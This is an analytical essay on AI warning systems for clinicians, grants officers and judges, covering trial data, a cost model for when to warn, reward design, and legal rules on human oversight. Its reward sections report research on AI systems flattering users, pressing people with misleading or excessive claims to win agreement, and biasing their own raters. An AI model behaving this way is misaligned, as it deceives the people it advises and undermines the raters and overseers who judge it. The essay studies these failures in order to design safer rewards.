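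| Reviewers' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe and appropriate** | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| **Neutral** | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| **Unsafe or inappropriate** | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| **All alerts** | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| **Response judged justified** | 180 (92%) | 86 (15%) | 18 (8%) |

If an override means rejecting the advice entirely, only 8% of overrides were appropriate. Overrides of drug-allergy alerts, by contrast, are usually appropriate.

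Clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice outright, compared with 22% of the sound advice, but they fully followed about a fifth of each. These rates are rough because the reviewers rated only 42 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate.

The reviewers seem to have approved a response mainly when it matched their own view of the advice. They judged 180 of the full acceptances justified, the same as the number of sound alerts that clinicians fully accepted. They judged 18 rejections justified, and clinicians had rejected 17 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice. Similar totals don't prove that these were the same cases, but if they were, the reviewers almost never thought a clinician had a good reason to reject advice that the reviewers considered sound.

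They may have been right, but safe and appropriate advice isn't always worth following. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. Clinicians only had to acknowledge the pop-up, so one who knew that a patient couldn't afford another test might not have recorded that.

In 487 of the 716 responses that the reviewers judged unjustified, clinicians followed only part of the advice. Some probably ignored the most important part, while others may have followed that part and skipped the rest. In OpenAI's example of a success, the final notes include the diagnosis of anaemia but no iron test, so a strict reviewer could have counted that as only partly following the advice.

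### Why heeded warnings may not help patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 might have a treatment failure, 8 of them because of mistakes the tool can catch. If clinicians acted on half of the warnings, the tool would prevent four failures, and the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. A trial like this one would need roughly 50,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that fall. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a larger one, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

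A good decision can also look like a failure. In the rollout study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic they didn't need. If a warning persuades a clinician not to prescribe one, the patient may come back with the same cough.

But the warnings may have improved the notes more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different tool in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* At two clinics, 21 health workers wrote treatment plans for 660 patients, got comments from a language model and could then revise the plans. A physician then saw each patient independently, provided the actual treatment and later compared the health worker's original and final plans without knowing which was which.

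The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the comments were helpful. Academic physicians who read some of the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that would have. The revised plans didn't detect significantly more disease.

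The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. Part of the problem was that the model received only what the health worker had written. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health worker's plan and the physician's.

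These health workers had less training than most primary care clinicians and would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. They also knew their plans wouldn't affect anyone's treatment, so they may have checked the advice less carefully. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat better notes as proof of better care. A grants officer could respond to a warning by writing a more persuasive explanation, and a reviewer who read only the file would think her decisions had improved.

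### What a newer model would change

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have long since replaced. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much patients would benefit from a current model, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark". Three of the rollout's safety reports involved problems that GPT-4o failed to prevent, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A newer model might catch more of these and be better at choosing which problems deserve a red alert.

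A stronger model would have less room to improve the share of red alerts that are safe and appropriate, which was already 92%. OpenAI concluded that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor", but OpenAI sells the models, and in Nigeria the advice was about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Some of the difficulties at Penda would remain with any model. No model can take account of a symptom that nobody asked about, and a warning is awkward to act on once the patient has heard the plan. A stronger model could make the timing worse if it took longer to answer.

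### Ranking people by unresolved warnings

Penda roughly halved its "left in red" rate without blocking any decisions, and clinicians officially remained free to disagree. But the rate includes both considered disagreements and warnings nobody read, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate could reflect either.

One clinician had good reason to prescribe injections, because the patient was vomiting everything. The clinician complained in the study's survey that "the AI rates me red" for this, even after documenting the vomiting. Once Penda ranks clinicians by such alerts, a clinician in this position has to choose between the treatment they think is right and a better ranking.

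Such cases may not be rare. The physicians who rated the notes found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, compared with 34% where it was green. The colour was informative, but they found no treatment error in about a third of the red visits. They found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits with a red diagnosis check, and visits with a red check for choice of tests had no more errors of that kind than visits with a green one. By the end of the study, about a tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. Some of them may have received few wrong alerts, but others may have given in to alerts they should have rejected.

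Ranking also puts somebody in the bottom tenth even if all their disagreements are sound. Penda used the ranks to offer coaching and praise, and Korom and colleagues don't mention any punishment. This softens the pressure, but clinicians may still worry about what a manager will do with the numbers later. Penda would have to compare how clinicians responded to unsound alerts before and after the ranking began to find out whether it made them accept bad advice.

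This kind of ranking would suit a grants office even less, because officers can reasonably disagree with a warning about values more often than clinicians can disagree with a warning about a missing oxygen reading. The fund could still copy the discussions of real cases and the coaching by colleagues, as long as some of the cases show an officer rightly rejecting a warning. If it wants to score each officer, it should base the score on the monthly sample that a colleague reads, and count both the unsound warnings the officer followed and the sound ones the officer dismissed.

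## Deciding when a warning is worth giving, and what the system should be rewarded for

A system that finds a possible conflict in the grants officer's decisions shouldn't always tell her about it. A warning helps if it is right and she changes her decision because of it, but it does harm if it is wrong and she follows it. Every warning also takes some of her time.

### A rule for when to warn

The fund should warn her when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

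p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·w·D

Here p is the chance that the warning is right, h is the chance that a right warning changes her decision, and L is the loss avoided when it does. The loss from interrupting her is c, w is the chance that a wrong warning changes a sound decision, and D is the loss when it does. The rule is only an illustration, but researchers have built fuller models from similar parts. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), for example, combines the chance that a person accepts advice, the expected loss from the resulting decision, and a penalty for giving advice, which varies by setting.

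Rearranging the rule gives the lowest p at which a warning is worth sending:

p > (c + w·D) ÷ (h·L + w·D)

Suppose L is 100, D is 60, c is 5 and w is 0.2. If correct warnings change the officer's decision half the time (h = 0.5), the fund should warn her when p is above 17/62, or about 0.27. If alert fatigue cuts h to 0.2, the threshold rises to 17/32, or about 0.53. About 32% of the warnings from the detector described earlier were correct, so its average warning is worth sending when h is 0.5 but not when h is 0.2.

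The less she listens, the more confident the system must be before it warns her. If h is below 0.05, even a warning that is certain to be right isn't worth the interruption. Stopping the warnings would save her time but wouldn't help the applicants, so the fund should send the warnings to a colleague or find out why she stopped listening.

The penalty for interrupting her should also include the effect on later warnings. *When not to help* (2025) models how too much advice makes people disengage and then miss advice that would have helped. Suppose one useless warning lowers h by one percentage point for the next 50 warnings, of which 32% are right. The loss is 0.01 × 0.32 × 100 × 50 = 16 points, more than three times the 5-point penalty for the interruption itself.

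Constant advice makes sense only under unusual conditions. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) found it was best when people made perfect use of the advice and weighing it was no burden, which means w and c are both zero in the rule above. In a large experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people made better decisions when an algorithm gave advice only where it was likely to help than when it always gave advice. They also responded better to the advice they got.

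### Who decides what a mistake costs

The fund can estimate h and w from its records, but not L or D. Setting them at 100 and 60 means the fund would accept losing five sound awards to correct three bad ones. Someone could reasonably object that the two mistakes are equally serious, since both send the money to the wrong applicant. Someone else might think it worse to talk an officer out of a sound decision, because she may trust her judgment less afterwards. With the same officer and detector, changing L to 60 and D to 100 would raise the threshold at h = 0.5 from 0.27 to 0.50.

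Whoever is accountable for the fund's money, such as a committee of the city council, should choose these numbers after hearing from officers and people who have applied, and should publish the choice. The officer is probably the best judge of c, but she shouldn't choose all the numbers alone, since she could prevent most warnings by setting D high enough. The company that sells the software shouldn't choose them either, because it doesn't answer to the applicants.

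The committee also has to decide what counts as a right warning. In the earlier example, five reviewers agreed that 20 of 100 accurate warnings gave good reason to change the award, and disagreed about another 40. So p for an average warning is between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on how the fund treats the disputed ones.

### What a system learns from acceptance

L and D are hard to agree on, while anyone can count how often the officer changes an award after a warning. A developer might therefore tune the system to raise that share:

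acceptance rate = p·h + (1 − p)·w

This formula gives as much credit for a sound award she drops as for a bad one she corrects. It also leaves out c, L and D.

A system can raise acceptance by warning her only when she is likely to agree. Suppose it gives her 45 correct warnings in a year, and she rejects all 30 about people with gaps in their employment and accepts the other 15. If the system stops sending those 30, she will accept every correct warning she gets, but nobody will point out her most damaging habit.

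Another way is to press harder, with more urgent wording or a longer list of accusations. That makes her more likely to give way whether or not the warning is right. With 32% of warnings right and the same costs as before, the results might look like this:

| | Plain warnings | Pressing warnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Right warnings that change her decision (h)** | 50% | 80% |
| **Wrong warnings that change her decision (w)** | 20% | 70% |
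| **Acceptance rate** | 30% | 73% |
| **Average benefit per warning, after costs** | 2.8 | −8.0 |

Acceptance more than doubles, but the system now does more harm than good.

The system could also flatter her. It might praise her fairness before suggesting a small change. If its reward includes her answer to "was this helpful?", it might score highest by telling her the award was fine.

### Advice that people like

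Sycophantic AI systems agree with people or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on questions that included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

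Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of the two approaches. Compared with criticism, endorsement had these effects:

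| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| **Willingness to apologise or put things right** | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were more willing to go back to it.

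The experiments had no neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Some people with real conflicts may also have been in the right, with no need to apologise. But in the imagined disputes, where the crowd had judged the participant's side to be at fault, participants still preferred the reply that said it wasn't, so a system trained on such ratings would learn to give that reply.

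A gentler tone doesn't solve this. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style and a machine-like one had about the same effect on people's judgments. Training for warmth can also make models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), this training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief.

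In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

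Ratings of this kind may be an especially poor basis for rewarding warnings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot with real users, reports that people often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it once they had a concrete answer. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers decided not to train directly on a model of these ratings. An inconsistency warning is much like a clarifying question, because both require more thought from the person before she gets what she came for.

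### How training magnifies a small preference

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual training method. A "reward model" learns to predict human ratings, and a language model then learns to score well on it without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

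Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing scores one point higher than correcting the mistake. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 3, it agrees 83% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring reply from increasingly large sets, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, so stronger training helps when the reward favours the truth.

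They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would leave the model agreeing 20% of the time, as before. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false, which is possible for trivia and not for most questions about values.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the people who write the questions also rate the replies, because they may share the mistake in the question. If this is true, the officer's reaction is a poor basis for rewarding a warning about her own decision.

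### Advice that changes minds

A developer could ignore what the officer likes and reward the system for changing her mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) suggests what might happen. It reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

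In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model trained to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. The language model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw the one with the highest score. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward depended only on the predicted change in opinion, so it did not discourage false claims.

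The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

The number of claims seems to have persuaded people more than the false claims did. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and that limiting its output cut this to about 12 and made it only as persuasive as humans. A warning system rewarded for acceptance might similarly cite dozens of old cases, perhaps all described accurately, but more than the officer could check before the award went out.

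She might also fail to notice that the system was often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 203 students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to use false information. In the first four conversations, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had been confident about and had got right. This is how often it changed the student's answer:

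| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answer after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students didn't learn the correct answer** | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so students who got no feedback showed no sign of having learned which kind of adviser they had. The officer is more like these students than the ones who got feedback, because she seldom finds out whether a warning was right.

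Being right gave the AI only a limited advantage. In another experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. Across the experiments, AI advisers that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them, but the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

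### Raters who contradict themselves

The fund could stop relying on the officer's reaction and ask other people to rate the warnings. AI developers already train models on ratings from hired workers, but those ratings have problems too.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. PRISM covers replies from AI models, and PluriHarms covers how harmful requests are. The paper counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

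The medians make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Only 20% of PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so the high median must come largely from people who rated few pairs. In PluriHarms, some of the "similar" requests differed in how harmful they were. But even when two requests meant the same thing, people's scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller test, in which ten people compared pairs of AI replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

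Raters also disagree with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can then be consistent while contradicting the other.

Removing the least consistent people, an obvious remedy, changes whose values count. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. They may have been more careful, but someone who scores every request 100 is also perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better models.

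### When an AI helps its own raters

AI can help raters judge more accurately if they can check its evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Keeping the AI's verdicts where it was confident and using the majority vote of several people for the other 280 sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

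Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pushed them towards an answer made it worse. Jain and colleagues could detect this because they had reference answers from a separate group of high-quality raters. Without those answers, they might have mistaken increasing deference to the AI for better accuracy.

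*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) offers some encouragement about harder tasks. A small model got 46% of a set of exam mathematics questions right. People were right 53% of the time when they critiqued its answers, and 56% when they critiqued the model's own critiques. But that model was far weaker than current ones, and people may not keep such a lead over a model that argues well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having raters.

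Developers could also warn raters when they are inconsistent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes an AI that infers a score from a reviewer's written comments and flags any mismatch with the score the reviewer gave. The paper also cautions that an AI's critique can influence which problems human supervisors notice.

This influence becomes circular if the model being trained also corrects the raters. Suppose raters prefer the shorter of two answers in 60 of 100 comparisons, but the model favours long answers. It challenges 30 of those 60 choices and none of the other 40, and the raters change 10 of the 30. The ratings are now evenly split, so the next version of the model learns to favour long answers more than the raters originally did. That version will then challenge more ratings. Meanwhile, the raters agree with the model more often, which a developer could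 easily take as a sign that both are improving.

A developer could avoid this circularity by using a different model for the corrections and collecting a random share of ratings without any AI help. The unassisted ratings matter more, because the second model may have learned the same bias from similar data. The grants fund needs the same precaution, because if its system learns the officer's standards from awards she changed after a warning, it is partly learning from its own warnings.

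### What to reward instead

A safer reward comes from independent reviewers who judge the case later, without seeing the wording of the warning or the officer's response. The system then earns credit for sound warnings and loses it for unsound ones, whether or not she followed them, so it gains nothing by flattering or pressing her. It could still avoid losing credit by raising only the most obvious conflicts. To discourage that, the reviewers should also read a sample of decisions that got no warning and count the conflicts the system missed.

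Independent reviewers may impose their own values. The officer's view after reflection is closer to her own standards, which the warnings are supposed to be about. Her immediate approval is not a good enough measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude, found that people tended to rate conversations favourably even when these risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or choices. After GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, but a person can remain satisfied for years with advice that was wrong.

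Waiting doesn't fully remove the effects of persuasion either. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. So when the fund gives the officer her old files to judge again, it should include some cases where she never got a warning. It should also repeat some cases with the applicants in a different order, since a view that changes with the order isn't a sound basis for training.

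Neither kind of review shows whether the warnings made any difference. To find out, the fund can let the system choose which warnings to send, then withhold some of them at random. Suppose the officer changes 50% of awards after a right warning, but also changes 10% when the system withholds such a warning, because she has second thoughts on her own. The warning's effect is then 40 percentage points, so h is 0.4, not 0.5. If w stays at 0.2, the threshold for sending a warning rises from 0.27 to 0.33, just above the 32% of the detector's warnings that are right.

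Random withholding can still mislead if the fund measures the wrong result. Hackenburg and colleagues had a proper control group, and their reward model was a success when measured by changed opinions. The fund needs the independent reviewers to judge which changed awards were improvements. If an officer has 45 correct warnings in a year and the system withholds one in five, she provides only nine cases for comparison, so the fund would have to be patient and combine results from many officers. It shouldn't withhold warnings when a mistake could cost someone their home that week, for the same reason that shadow mode was risky for urgent cases at Penda.

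The fund could use all three. It would base the reward on the reviewers' judgments, get h and w from the withheld warnings, and use the officer's later view to check the reviewers. If, on reflection, she keeps rejecting warnings that they consider sound, the system is probably enforcing their standards instead of hers.

People at the fund should also write the message and keep its form fixed. The system would then only choose which cases to raise and fill in the facts, so no reward could train it to flatter her or press her harder.

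## Keeping the final decision with the person

An AI warning can be hard for the grants officer to reject even when its wording is free of flattery and pressure, because the pressure may come from her employer or the law. Suppose each rejection takes her ten minutes to explain, goes into a log that her manager reads, and counts against her at her annual review. If an applicant later complains, the log will show that she had a warning and dismissed it. The rules still give her the final decision, but she would be unwise to reject warnings often.

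### A right to override that people can't use

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains that this power meant little because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

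The EDPS uses this case and others to challenge common assumptions about human oversight, including that a decision isn't automated as long as a human makes it in the end, and that explanations help people catch a system's mistakes. In an experiment the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The grants officer's message is also short and easy to understand, so she too might trust it more than she should.

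People with the power to override an automated decision also need a reason to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could have stopped wrong notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

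An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that they deferred to it, since they might have reached the same conclusions themselves. But if their own assessments would have matched the system's in only 80 of every 100 cases, they gave up their own view in at least 15 of the other 20. An auditor can calculate this only if the police record their own assessment before they see the system's.

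An organisation can also discourage refusals without banning them, as Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved warnings may have done.

### Blame for ignoring a warning

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who misses something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the hypothetical lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or a lung cancer. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by the radiology software company AZmed, 1,334 American adults took part in five groups. The groups differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

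In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. If the AI had found it, 72.9% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with about 56% if the radiologist hadn't used an AI and 50% if the AI had missed the bleed too. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly once they knew the AI's error rates, and the 72.9% fell to about 49%.

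The participants read short descriptions of the case and didn't hear lawyers argue or deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. But the experiment reflects an imbalance that radiologists face. A patient may sue a radiologist for ignoring a correct warning, but radiologists rarely get credit in court for the false alarms they were right to ignore.

The same imbalance could affect the officer, even if her critics are auditors or journalists instead of jurors. Suppose she expects 10 points of blame for refusing a warning that proves right, but only 1 point for following one that proves wrong, because she can point to the system. If p is the chance that the warning is right, refusing exposes her to more blame whenever

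10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

About 32% of her detector's warnings are right, so to protect herself she should obey the average warning, even though it is probably wrong.

### Warnings to judges in China

Chinese courts have deployed software that works much like an inconsistency warning. It finds earlier cases similar to the one a judge is deciding, and some systems issue a warning if the draft judgment departs from them.

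Court leaders in China used to review judges' rulings directly, but reforms that began in 2014 restricted this practice. According to China Justice Observer, a legal news site, the push for similar judgments in similar cases came partly from a fear of leaving judges unsupervised. The Supreme People's Court's *关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见* (2018), an official opinion on judicial responsibility, bars leaders from approving judgments in cases they didn't hear, with some exceptions. It also calls for software that monitors trials and their results for deviations.

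*Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) describes Faxin 2.0, a national system that warns judges when a judgment is too far from the average in similar cases. *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge Under Observation") (Fan, 2024) describes systems that build a model from similar cases and issue an alert when a judgment differs greatly from it, so that court leaders can step in. Courts have developed many of their own platforms, so practice varies from place to place.

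Fan writes that supervisors can also look up each judge's cases, what the judge did at each step, and how far the judge departed from preset standards. The judge can't tell whether anybody is looking. Performance reviews influence judges' rank and bonuses, and Papagianneas and Junius warn that departing from the consensus could seriously harm a judge's career.

Under the 2018 opinion, a judge must search for similar cases. If the case might end differently from similar ones, the judge must write a report on the search and explain it to colleagues. A judgment that would change the standard the court has applied in such cases must go to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee. If the judges hearing the case reject the specialists' majority view, they must record their reasons and ask a court leader to supervise the case, which they don't have to do if they agree.

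Leaders have further powers over certain sensitive cases. They may read the file and ask for progress reports, but they must record that they intervened. They may not change the proposed judgment or order the judges to accept their view. If they disagree, they can take the decision away from the judges by sending the case to the adjudication committee, whose decision the judges must carry out.

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe a stricter practice. He writes that after a deviation alert, judges must justify the departure to court leaders before they can proceed. He also found that court authorities often decide what counts as a similar case. The 2018 opinion doesn't require approval after every alert, and Luo doesn't say how many courts do, so his account may not apply to all of them.

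Formal rules give considerable protection to judges' authority to decide. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court (2022) bars AI from replacing a judge's decision, however good the technology becomes. It allows AI results only as a reference, leaves responsibility with the people who decide, and gives users the right to decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, said again in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

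But the 2022 opinion also lets managers use AI results as a reference when they supervise judges. It lists deviation warnings under court management, separately from the tools that help judges with their cases. A warning may therefore reach a supervisor even if the judge exercises the right to decline assistance. The rule that judges bear responsibility could even add to the pressure to follow the software, because a judge who rejects its result will have to answer for that decision.

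Nobody seems to have shown how these warnings affect judgments. Papagianneas and Junius say there is no empirical proof that the Faxin system makes outcomes more consistent, and they studied official documents instead of judges' behaviour. Fan argues that a self-interested judge would use less discretion and meet the formal standards. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how many judges do so. The Decoder reports an official claim that court AI cut judges' average workload by more than a third, but that figure doesn't measure whether their decisions improved.

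The effect of the warnings would also be hard to separate from that of other controls. *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("How Trial Management Works"; Fan, 2025) reports that courts have promoted leaders' review of judgments and new indicators of trial quality since 2023. A study would need to compare similar cases with and without warnings, then have independent lawyers judge the drafts that changed.

Papagianneas and Junius add that scholars often treat the loss of discretion as a side effect of these systems, though greater control may be the goal. The grants fund wants the officer to keep her discretion, which limits what it can learn from China about making warnings work. But the Chinese rules do show that an organisation can affirm a person's authority in one article and weaken it in another.

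### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential public assistance, and software that helps judges apply the law. If the officer's city were in the EU, her system could well be on the list.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a listed system if it meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher's finished grades depart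 from the teacher's usual pattern.

A check that runs after the officer has chosen, and leaves any change to her, therefore fits condition (c) better than one that suggests a ranking while she is still reading the files. The Act doesn't define "proper human review", but it would be hard to call it a review if she routinely clicked "change" without opening either file.

Even a well-timed warning might not qualify, because condition (c) is about past decisions and some of the warnings the officer gets compare an award with her written note instead. The fund might have to rely on another condition, which covers systems meant to improve the result of a completed human activity. The general requirement is also hard to meet, because a warning that works will change some outcomes. The fund could answer that the officer's review changes them, not the software, but that answer would be weak if she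 almost always followed the warnings.

Despite the exemption, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which in EU data protection law means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work. A system that predicts whether one payment will solve an applicant's problems is probably profiling the applicant, and one that models the officer's habits might be profiling her. The teacher example suggests that legislators didn't consider every check of a person's record to be profiling, because otherwise the exemption would cover very little. But a fund that used the warnings to rate its officers would have a weaker case for exemption, and the Act separately lists software for evaluating workers as high-risk.

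Under the Act as adopted, a supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. If the exemption doesn't apply, Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give these people the necessary training and authority. Neither article explicitly stops a manager from holding it against an employee when they reject the system's output, although doing so would make the employee's authority doubtful.

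The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so the fund would have to solve this by limiting who reads the logs and what they use them for.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. For uses such as public assistance, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on Article 6 with practical examples. A city planning such a system should check the current dates and guidance before relying on the exemption.

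### Consistency against discretion

The aim behind China's deviation warnings has defenders in very different legal systems. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that unwanted variation between judgments is a serious injustice. They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three. Real defendants with similar cases may therefore get very different punishments depending on the judge, and no one can detect this by looking at a single case.

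They also argue that reducing variation makes judgments more accurate, even if the average judgment stays wrong. They use a standard formula for average squared error, in which bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

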